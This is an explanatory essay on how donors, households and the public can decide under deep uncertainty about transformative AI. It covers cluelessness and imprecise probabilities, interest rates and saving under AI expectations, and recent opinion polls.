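A government can prepare for several AI scenarios at once, but a donor with a small budget usually has to pick one or two projects. Suppose she wants her money to have the best possible effect on the long-run future, counting everyone who will ever live. She could pay for alignment research, a campaign to slow AI down, work that prepares institutions for superintelligence, or aid to people alive now. She can predict fairly well what the aid will do over the next few years, but she may be clueless about the next few centuries, with no adequate basis for ranking the four options by their long-run effects.

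### Why small acts have large unknown effects

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman used this problem to argue against judging acts by their consequences. Many acts change who comes to exist, and each of those people has effects that last as long as humanity does. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) summarizes his argument, the consequences we can foresee are "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) illustrates this with a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who had saved a boy from drowning in the Danube and said the boy was Adolf Hitler.

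Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such effects neither fade with time nor cancel each other out. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays her, and everyone she meets, by a few seconds. That is enough to change which child some couple conceives that day, and everything that child later does. Even if each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the effects don't cancel, because the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. It is about 80 units after 10,000 effects and 800 after a million.

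Greaves argues that this ignorance is harmless for decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value of helping, so we can decide based on the effects we foresee. She calls this simple cluelessness. Burch-Brown is similarly optimistic in *Clues for consequentialists* (2014), a reply to Lenman, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even though we don't know most of the consequences of any one act.

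Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of one act would be much better than those of another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bed nets. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Outside funding may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

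Alignment research fits this description too. It may prevent a catastrophe, but it can also make AI more profitable and speed up the race, as Nielsen's example of training on human ratings shows. The donor knows of no similar way that withholding funds would speed up the race.

### If all bets are off, are the odds equal?

A donor who can't predict what will happen after superintelligence might take the shortcut of treating every outcome as equally likely, which would at least give them a number to work with. This applies the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another.

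Greaves illustrates the standard objection to the principle of indifference with a bookshelf. Someone is about to take down a book, and you know only that its cover has a single color. If you list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half. If you list ten colors, it gives red one tenth. The probability it gives human extinction also depends on how you list the possibilities.

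| How the donor divides the outcomes | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Humanity dies out or survives | 50% |
| Humanity dies out, survives without power, or flourishes | 33% |
| The number of survivors, from 0 to 8 billion | About 1 in 8 billion |
| Every possible list of survivors | 1 in 2^8,000,000,000 |

Suppose a grant would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. It would lower the risk by 5 percentage points if the donor uses the first row and by 3.3 if she uses the second. It would achieve practically nothing if she uses either of the last two rows, so whether she should make the grant or buy bed nets instead depends on how she wrote the list.

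For quantities that vary continuously, it may not even be clear which division is natural. Suppose the transition to superintelligence will take between 1 and 10 years. The chance that it takes less than two years is 11 percent if every duration is equally likely, but 56 percent if every speed is equally likely, even though speed and duration describe the same facts.

Taken literally, the shortcut also implies, like the strong version of Vinge's claim, that no way of preparing for superintelligence would be better than any other.

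Greaves does not reject indifference altogether. Doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials, because the statistics need a starting assumption. Mogensen describes a case, from the philosopher James Joyce, in which equal odds are clearly right. You draw a coin with a black side and a grey side from an urn. For every coin biased towards black, the urn holds one equally biased towards grey. You know nothing about your coin's bias, but you should still give grey a 50 percent chance because you know that the urn is balanced. Nobody has similar knowledge about superintelligence. The arguments for and against a catastrophe differ in kind, and Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires equal odds whenever arguments are inconclusive.

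### A grant that could help or harm

If the evidence does not support a single probability, the donor can use a set of them, which philosophers call imprecise probabilities. A probability is "admissible" if the evidence does not rule it out. Suppose an alignment grant changes the chance of a good future by somewhere between −1 and +2 percentage points, so it could do harm or good. These figures are invented and much too large for a real donor, but smaller ones would raise the same problem.

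Mogensen examines the **maximality rule**, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if its expected value is higher under every admissible probability. Making the grant is better than keeping the money at +2 points and worse at −1, so the rule favors neither. This does not mean the options are equally good. If they were, adding 0.1 points to the grant's value would make it the better choice. Here, that only shifts the range to −0.9 to +2.1, so the options remain unranked.

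The next table adds the donor's other options. In one admissible view, alignment research works, while a slowdown mainly holds back careful developers. In the other, alignment research speeds up the race, a slowdown provides useful time, and early rules for AI do slight harm because they protect the leading companies. Aid has no effect on the chance of a good future in either view. The entries are in percentage points, and the regrets are calculated as in the first section.

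| Grant | Research works | Research feeds the race | Average at equal odds | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | +2 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Slowing AI | −1 | +1.5 | +0.25 | −1 | 3 |
| Preparing institutions | +1 | −0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | 1.7 |
| Aid now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For any two of the grants, one is better in the first view and the other in the second, so the maximality rule permits all four. Three other rules each pick a different grant. Alignment research ranks first under equal odds, aid under maximin, and preparing institutions under minimax regret. Mogensen also discusses a stricter rule that permits an option only if it ranks first under at least one admissible probability, which would leave alignment research and slowing AI.

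Two grants can be comparable even when their ranges overlap. If the ranges for two research teams overlap but one team would do half a point better than the other in both views, the donor should prefer that team.

She can also do better by combining grants. If half the money buys half the effect, splitting her budget equally between alignment research and slowing AI gains 0.5 points in the first view and 0.25 in the second. The combination beats aid in both views, although neither grant does so alone. Mogensen describes a similar pair of bets that the philosopher Adam Elga used to criticize permissive rules. One bet wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5, but the maximality rule lets a person decline them one after the other.

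A donor should therefore judge her grants as a group. But splitting has no advantage if there is a third admissible view in which both grants do harm, for example because any publicity about powerful AI attracts more investors.

Mogensen's example is meant to be a much easier case than AI. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The malaria charity looks like the obvious choice.

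Long-run effects could easily reverse this. Mogensen cites Bostrom's estimate that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, cutting the risk by one in ten quadrillion is worth one life, and nobody can say whether bed nets raise or lower the risk by that much. Mogensen concludes that someone who follows the maximality rule need not prefer the malaria charity to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

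He doubts that projects aimed directly at the far future avoid the problem, because nobody has good evidence that they achieve their ultimate aims. A commenter in the forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* objects that uncertainty about a malaria charity should not affect uncertainty about MIRI. This is fair, because how much we know differs from case to case. Work on AI risk is at least aimed at the outcome that matters most here, whereas bed nets would affect it only by accident. The donor would still have to show that the work does more good than harm.

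Mogensen is also more cautious than his conclusion suggests. He can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies on the reader's intuition that they should be. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating how little we know.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that the donor can't even list what might happen, which we have so far assumed she can do. Some relevant outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and others are too vague to value. For example, "humans stay in control of AI" could describe a thriving democracy or a permanent dictatorship. If that outcome could be worth anything from −20 to +100 compared with an AI takeover, a grant that makes it 1 percentage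 point more likely has an expected value between −0.2 and +1. Even if she knew the probability exactly, she would not know whether to make the grant.

DiGiovanni would calculate a strategy's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the missing detail. If neither of two strategies has the higher expected value in every case, we should suspend judgment between them. Robust satisficing does not avoid the difficulty, because the donor can't check whether a plan is good enough in a future she hasn't imagined.

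Some critics reply that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni (2026), in a summary also called *Cluelessness*, answers that discovering one new consideration should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, so good and bad are no longer equally likely. People have already found many considerations that changed their view of what helps, so a donor can't assume the perfect balance that someone who had discovered nothing could.

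Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, uses the term **crucial consideration** for an idea or fact that would overturn a plan instead of just improving it. He gives the example of a hiker who is carefully adjusting her route when she notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, which makes all her adjustments worthless.

Bostrom's main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But it could also produce terrible weapons, so perhaps we should not. If we refuse, less responsible people will develop it, so we should fund it after all. But if the responsible people are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare. Then again, nobody may prepare seriously until a large project begins, and an early project would take longer,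 so we should start now. Finally, superintelligence could protect us from nanotechnology but not the other way round, so it would be better to build superintelligence first and oppose the funding. Bostrom sees no reason to think the series ends there.

A simple model shows how much this should worry the donor. Suppose that each undiscovered consideration has a chance q of reversing a plan's effect and does not change its size. With n of them still to come, the plan's expected value is

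(1 − 2q)^n

times her present estimate. If q is 20 percent, one undiscovered consideration reduces the value to 60 percent of the estimate, and five reduce it to about 8 percent. The plan is still worth something as long as q is below one half. But if q could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, even one undiscovered consideration leaves it open whether the plan does good or harm.

Greaves points out that people choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also face strong reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them, yet few feel paralyzed. She takes seriously the possibility that donors worry too much.

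DiGiovanni answers that we can trust our judgment where we understand how things work and have often succeeded before. Bostrom similarly argues that billions of people have tried to live a good life and learned from the results, but nobody has practised improving the next billion years. This difference is real, but it does not show exactly where judgment stops being useful, and a donor thinking about the next 20 years of AI is somewhere between these two cases.

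### Making a best guess, or setting the far future aside

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile beliefs, which new evidence could easily change. The donor can then give a precise probability while admitting that it is a poor one. Based on the table above, she should fund alignment research if she gives "research works" a probability above about 45 percent, and slowing AI if she gives it less. Preparing institutions is never the best option, though it comes close when the probability is around 45 percent.

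DiGiovanni objects that choosing 50 percent over 40 would be arbitrary, not merely difficult. Lewis replies, according to DiGiovanni, that our intuitions about which act is better need only be slightly more accurate than chance. Nobody has been able to check whether our intuitions are that accurate about effects across the whole future. A best guess does have one practical advantage, because other people can see what it assumes and argue with it.

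Fragile beliefs also make research valuable. If the two views are equally likely, the donor's best grant is worth 0.5 points. If she could first learn which view was correct, she would gain 2 points half the time and 1.5 the other half, or 1.75 on average. Settling the question would therefore be worth up to 1.25 points, more than twice as much as the best grant she can make without the answer.

Another response is to set aside the effects about which we are clueless and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni calls this "bracketing" and explores it in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Bracketing would arguably favor causes with near-term benefits. The obvious objection is that it gives up on the donor's aim of achieving the best long-run effect. But she may have other reasons to act. DiGiovanni notes that cluelessness about total consequences does not affect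 values such as honesty and compassion.

A donor who considers only near-term effects could still favor work on AI over aid, because an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today. At GiveWell's 2018 estimate, $36 million spent on bed nets would save about 8,000 children. A grant of the same size that cut the risk of near-term extinction by one in a million would also save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is a very small reduction, but the donor would have to know that her grant did not raise the risk instead.

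### If AI dominates the future

In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, questions whether donors should fund AI safety because AI will shape everything that comes later, as many of them reason. He accepts the premise for the sake of argument but questions the conclusion. A future dominated by AI could be ruled by software, by digital copies of human brains, or by people who had gradually added technology to their own brains. Power might be concentrated or widely shared. The change might take decades or centuries, and even fast progress might be spread across a whole economy of machines.

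Technical safety work aimed at a single powerful system helps in only some of these cases. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance of very rapid progress, a 50 percent chance that such progress would be concentrated in a few systems, and a 50 percent chance that she could identify those systems beforehand. The chance that all three are true is 12.5 percent. Work directed at those systems would need to do eight times as much good when it succeeds to match work that helps in every scenario.

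Supporters of focusing on sudden, concentrated change argue that it has the highest stakes and offers the most influence. Vinding replies that bad values could also become permanent through slow change, and that donors might have a better chance of preventing this. Laws and social norms could influence many AI systems at once. Vinding does not dismiss safety research, but wants donors to consider general values, institutions and diplomatic relations too.

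In an earlier essay, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding warned that the meaning of "focus on AI" can shift. It can mean little more than "focus on the long-term future", or it can mean focusing on a few software systems, and this narrower focus needs a separate argument. He also called for more research into what altruists should prioritize.

His doubts about rapid progress now look mistaken. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the best language models went from barely coherent in 2019 to outscoring PhD-level experts on difficult science questions by 2025. But his point about the missing steps in the argument still holds, because a donor can know that progress is rapid without knowing which kind of work will help.

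### Keeping good futures within reach

Vinding's preferred alternatives include building up money and a movement that altruists can direct once they know more. This has option value only if better information arrives while the donor can still use it. It may not arrive in time, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that once AI's total research effort matched that of humans, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

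"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" considers what would have happened if the events of 1925 to 2025 had occurred ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we need to prepare for more than alignment, because some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence can solve them and some solutions work only in advance. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards. The preparations they recommend include spreading data centers across democratic countries, building AI tools that help groups make decisions, and starting work on rules for the rights of digital beings and for property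 in space.

MacAskill makes a further case for looking beyond survival in the essay series *Better Futures*. The expected value of the future is humanity's chance of survival multiplied by how good the future would be if it survived. If the chance is 80 percent and the future would be a tenth as good as it could be, making survival certain would raise the expected value from 8 to 10 percent of the best possible. Making the future a fifth as good as it could be, with survival still at 80 percent, would raise it to 16 percent. The result depends on the guess of one tenth, which nobody can check.

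A donor who wants to improve the future may not know what a good one looks like. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) suggests aiming for an intermediate state, a society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. Similarly, a society could seek things useful for almost any goal, such as scientific knowledge, ways to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It should also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

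Forethought prefers this to designing a perfect society, because past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. It also thinks that dealing with urgent problems one at a time is not enough, because doing so gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare.

Bostrom's 2014 talk made a comparison with chess. A player can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so she judges positions by features such as king safety and control of the center. A donor could use an intermediate state to judge AI policies in the same way. But chess players know which features matter because they have played a huge number of games, and no society has been through the transition to transformative AI.

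Forethought says its list is provisional, and some of its goals conflict. The stability a society needs to protect good institutions could also protect bad ones. Wealth and advanced technology are useful for almost any purpose, so they would also help a dictator. Even spreading data centers across several countries could backfire if it added competitors to the AI race.

A donor who aims for an intermediate state is therefore still clueless about the long-run effects, but she can check what a project achieves within a few years, such as whether it has made an agreement easier to enforce or given more people access to advanced AI. She can also ask the people she funds to state in advance what would show that they are doing harm, and pay them in stages so that she can stop if that evidence appears.

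## How a household saves when it expects a transformed economy

A household that expects transformative AI may think its members will one day be far richer, out of work or dead, and each of these beliefs affects how much is worth saving.

### Why abundance and extinction both discourage saving

A dollar saved is useful only if the household lives to spend it and still needs it then. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years will gain little from an extra dollar at that point, because of the same diminishing marginal utility that limits the risk Jones's planner accepts for growth. Someone who expects everyone to be dead by then will gain nothing. Either belief is a reason to spend more now, and people who would rather spend will lend only at a higher interest rate. In the simplest case,

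real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + γ × expected growth.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, growth is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and γ is the curvature of utility. Suppose impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. The real interest rate is then 3 percent if people expect growth of 2 percent, and 11 percent if they expect growth of 10 percent. If γ is 2, the rates are 5 and 21 percent. A yearly extinction risk of 1 percent adds one percentage point to each of these four rates.

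These rates apply if everyone expects the same future. A household that is alone in its belief still faces the ordinary market rate, so it has a reason to change how much it saves. Suppose that rate is 3 percent, impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1. If the household expects its consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, it values a dollar saved for ten years about as much as a dollar spent today. If it expects growth of 10 percent, the saved dollar is worth 47 cents to it. If it expects growth of 2 percent and a 5 percent chance of extinction each year, the saved dollar is worth 60 cents.

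How much a household should save depends on how it expects its own consumption to grow. A worker who thinks AI will make the economy rich but leave her without a salary has a reason to save more.

### What bond markets seem to expect

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use the relation in reverse to infer investors' beliefs about AI from real interest rates. They consider AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or kills everyone. With γ at 1, expected growth of 30 percent would push the real rate to 31 percent, far above any seen before. In an earlier forum post, they noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

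A 2023 draft paper tested the link between growth and interest rates by comparing real rates with long-run growth forecasts in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectation of growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. This supports the direction of the argument, but changes in expected growth explained only 1 to 10 percent of the variation in the changes in real rates. The section meant to establish cause and effect, using news about patents, was unfinished. The half-point effect also implies that a jump in growth from 2 to 10 percent would raise the rate by about 4 points, instead of the 8 that the relation gives when γ is 1.

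One objection is that fast growth might not make extra money less useful. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) describes economic growth as "not really one thing". If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years, even rich people would have a strong reason to want more money. Chow and colleagues accept that growth would not raise interest rates if new goods kept extra money as valuable as before. The same holds if people care only about how much they have compared with others. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that most investors who expect AI to make them rich probably also expect extra money to matter less to them, so low rates are still some evidence that investors do not expect AGI soon.

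Uncertainty about growth can also lower the rate, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. If growth follows a bell curve, uncertainty lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. Suppose γ is 2, impatience is 1 percent, and AI raises expected growth from 2 to 4 percent and the standard deviation of growth from 2 to 20 percentage points. The rate then falls from about 4.9 to 1 percent, even though people expect to be richer.

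Real rates have risen since the start of the decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the US natural rate, the real short-term rate that would hold without temporary disturbances, are about one percentage point higher than in 2020. This rise is small compared with what the relation predicts for transformative growth, and AI news does not seem to explain it. Their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day windows around major model releases.

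Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found a similar pattern in American government bonds. They studied 30 AI model release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, mainly around releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. If γ is 2, the simple relation would mean that the average release lowered either investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download, which is a further puzzle.

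It would be odd for investors to treat faster AI progress as bad news for growth, and there are other explanations. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions that pessimistic reading. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung and colleagues propose instead that AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer. Another possibility is that the gains go to shareholders, while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less. The abstract of a 2026 paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. If such a model is right, low rates are compatible with a strong belief in transformative AI.

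### Saving to get ahead of other households

A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had reached almost the opposite result in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In this model, transformative AI replaces all human labor, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI that does their jobs. Each household's share of this AI labor is proportional to its wealth when the replacement happens, raised to the power λ. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household 10 percent richer than another gets a 10 percent larger share, and if λ is 2, a 21 percent larger share.

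This gives households a reason to compete. Suppose λ is 1 and there are two households, each with wealth of 100. If one saves an extra 20, its share of AI labor rises from 50 to about 55 percent. If the other does the same, both are back at 50 percent but have spent less. Both would be better off agreeing not to compete, but each has a reason to save more whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

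More saving normally pushes interest rates down. In this model, though, owning capital brings a claim on AI labor and lending money does not. People will lend only if the interest makes up for the claim they give up, so interest rates stay high even as the ordinary return on capital falls. The table shows the predicted first-year rates under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one from Metaculus and one from Cotra. The Metaculus forecast puts more weight on an early arrival.

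| How strongly wealth decides (λ) | Cotra, 1-year rate | Cotra, 30-year rate | Metaculus, 1-year rate | Metaculus, 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no competition) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

When λ is 1, households initially save around 80 percent of what the economy produces. Without competition, they would consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be rich later. Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects that obstacles missing from the model would make real responses much milder.

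The race to save depends mostly on the assumption that wealth at the moment of transformation fixes each household's share of AI labor forever. The model also keeps the total amount of AI labor constant. If companies could build more AI systems and sell their services, a household that saved late could still buy some, and the race would matter less. The model also gives all households the same starting wealth and beliefs, so it cannot show what happens to people who have nothing to save.

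American real rates are far below 10 percent, so investors as a whole do not seem to be acting on these expectations. In a forum summary, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca says that he does not intend strong claims about social welfare, and that if transformative AI never came, the capital people had built up would eventually let them consume more. Blockworks, a financial news site, quotes him as saying that this model and the later one "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", but that range runs from near zero to above 16 percent, which gives a household little help in planning.

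### Whether AI shares can replace a lost income

Maresca's households try to secure a claim on AI by owning capital in general. They could also buy shares in AI companies, as insurance against losing their income. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how this motive affects share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the outline and a preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

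In the main example, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so she consumes 25 percent less. Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15 to 32 percent, and their dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends grow by 20 percent. Because the investor is poorer, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to her when γ is 4. AI shares therefore work like fire insurance, paying the most when she most needs the money.

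Listed AI shares provide only partial insurance, because the public cannot buy much of the AI capital that gains from the singularity. Founders and early investors hold some of it, and some will belong to companies that don't exist yet. If ordinary investors could buy these claims, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra price they pay for listed AI shares would disappear.

When the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.1 percent, AI shares cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. At a chance of 1 percent, these ratios rise to 26.5 and 13.3. If a fifth of singularities also cause extinction, they fall to 20.5 and 12, because extinction makes the shares worthless in some of the cases the investor wanted to insure against.

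A high price for AI shares may therefore reflect fear as well as optimism about profits. The protection these shares offer is also expensive. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1 percent, AI shares pay a dividend of about 3.8 percent of their price and other shares about 7.5 percent. Someone who holds AI shares gives up the difference every year the singularity does not come.

Chen's model is more useful for explaining share prices than for working out how many AI shares would make up for a lost salary. It cannot answer the second question because it assumes the 25 percent loss, which already includes whatever the investor earns from her shares. The shares also might not pay off even if AI transformed the economy. Chow and colleagues point out that the winning company could be closed to public investors or might have promised to give away its largest profits, or that a government might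 seize those profits.

Public transfers could matter more than a household's portfolio. Chen considers a larger singularity in which total consumption grows tenfold but the household's own consumption halves. If the government taxed AI owners at 30 percent and wasted about a quarter of the revenue, transfers would still leave the household with 3.5 times its earlier consumption. Chen's paper also argues that people who cannot insure themselves may reasonably want to block AI development, even when the total gains are large. Chen warns in the preface that the proof of this claim is incorrect as written, although it holds if the model leaves out extinction.

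### What worried workers plan to do

In December 2025, 21 percent of American workers expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year, up from 11 percent in December 2024. About 10 percent feared losing their own job to AI in the later survey. The shift in savings plans is the opposite of what economists usually expect, which is that people who fear losing their income will save more while they still have it. These figures come from *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. They used a nationally representative online survey of about 1,300 household heads and analyzed the answers of those who had jobs.

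Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save less. This estimate controls for survey year, demographics, finances, location, employment and whether a worker's saving rate had recently fallen. The last control matters because people who have had a bad year may be gloomier about both AI and their savings. Among the worried workers, men and people over 45 were especially likely to expect to save less.

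The cost of living seems to have affected workers' saving plans more than worry about AI did. In 2025, 41 percent of workers said they could not afford the goods and services they had bought a year earlier. This had about twice the estimated effect of worrying about AI, and workers who reported both were the most likely to expect to save less.

Chapleau and colleagues conclude that job worries mattered more overall than the survey year, but their estimates support this only weakly. Compared with unworried workers in 2024, workers worried about AI were about 15 percentage points more likely to say they expected to save less, both in 2024 and in 2025. But unworried workers in 2025 were also 10 points more likely to say so, which means that worrying about AI added only about 5 points that year.

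A survey of intentions cannot show whether these workers went on to save less or whether AI was the reason. They may have doubted that they would have anything left to save because they expected to lose their jobs soon or were already short of money. The survey also counted only money that people planned to save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who planned to move her monthly savings into AI shares would count as saving less. If about 10 percent of 1,300 people were worried, the second wave included at most about 130 worried workers, which makes the results for smaller groups such as older men uncertain.

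The finding does not support Chow and colleagues' theory either, even though both involve lower saving. The households in their theory save less because they expect either to become rich or to die, whereas the workers in Boston's study feared becoming poorer.

### How people behaved under earlier threats

The fear of nuclear war during the Cold War is a closer parallel to the fear of extinction. Chow and colleagues cite several studies of this fear and saving by the economist Joel Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett. One compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found some sign that people saved less where they were more afraid. The 2023 draft says another study, based on a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, linked greater fear to higher saving, which would contradict the theory the study is cited to support. This is probably a slip, because the study is titled *Diminished Expectations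 of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*.

These studies show only correlations, which other differences could explain. For example, countries that felt threatened may also have had different pension systems. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, some of whom would badly need their savings.

The evidence is stronger on how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached different parts of Malawi at different times, people whose life expectancy rose saved more and spent more on education. In another experiment there, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in farming and livestock. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and each additional year of life expectancy raised years of schooling by about 3 percent.

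Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to about 60 years. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A genetic test is far more certain than any forecast of AI, so a student who reads that P(doom) is 10 percent would probably react much less. People who expect to die early may also save for their children, a motive that disappears if everyone dies. No comparable study appears to have measured whether beliefs about AI change how long people study, what work they choose or whether they have children.

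### Choices that hold up if the change comes soon, late or never

A household can use minimax regret to compare saving plans without assigning probabilities to different futures. In an invented example, a household earns 100 during its working years and is then retired for equally long. It can save 0, 20 or 40, without interest. Its pension is 20 if AI changes little before it retires, 500 if everyone shares in abundance, and 5 if AI replaces workers and the government can no longer afford much support. In a fourth scenario, humanity dies out before the household retires. The table shows how far each plan falls short of the best of the three in each scenario, as a percentage of one period's consumption, assuming that γ is 1.

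| Amount saved | Little change | Shared abundance | Workers lose out | Extinction | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| 20 | 11% | 17% | 26% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 | 0% | 35% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Under this rule, the household chooses the middle plan. It would make the same choice if it ruled out just one of "little change" and "workers lose out". It would save nothing only if it ruled out both, which requires great confidence that AI will arrive in time and that ordinary people will share in the gains. The amounts are made up, so the table can't be used to decide how much to save, but it shows why a belief in transformative AI does not by itself justify giving up on retirement savings. Borrowing heavily in the expectation of abundance is riskier still, because the household must repay the debt even if the abundance comes late or goes to someone else.

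For a student, AI's effect on jobs probably matters more than the risk of extinction. Suppose a degree would raise her earnings for 40 years, but there is an even chance that AI ends this advantage after 10. The expected benefit then falls from 40 years to 25. A 5 percent chance of extinction over the same period would reduce it by two years at most. Training that takes a decade and pays off slowly loses the most value if AI changes the job market early. The value of a short course that pays off within a few years, or of a subject she would be glad to have studied anyway, depends much less on when that happens.

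Decisions about having children are harder to postpone than decisions about saving. Someone who saves too little because of a mistaken forecast can save more later, though at a cost, but people can have children for only part of their lives. A couple who want a child but wait for experts to agree about AI may no longer be able to have one by the time the experts agree.

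## How the public judges AI risk by the future it expects

Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Opinion polls show roughly how far the public is from that agreement. They also allow a partial test of Bostrom's and Jones's models, in which people who expect greater benefits from AI should accept a higher risk to get them.

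### Where opinion stands in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 American adults by the research center AP-NORC in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter were happy with the pace. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was developing too quickly.

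Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same month, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development.

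*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five polls, because a single poll can mislead. Each used a random sample of between 1,300 and 3,500 American adults, and each found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one. In 2021, the ratio was about two to one.

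The size of the gap depends on the answers people can choose from. Pew offered a middle option, which 37 percent of Americans chose, while 9 percent gave a positive answer. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34 percent said more good.

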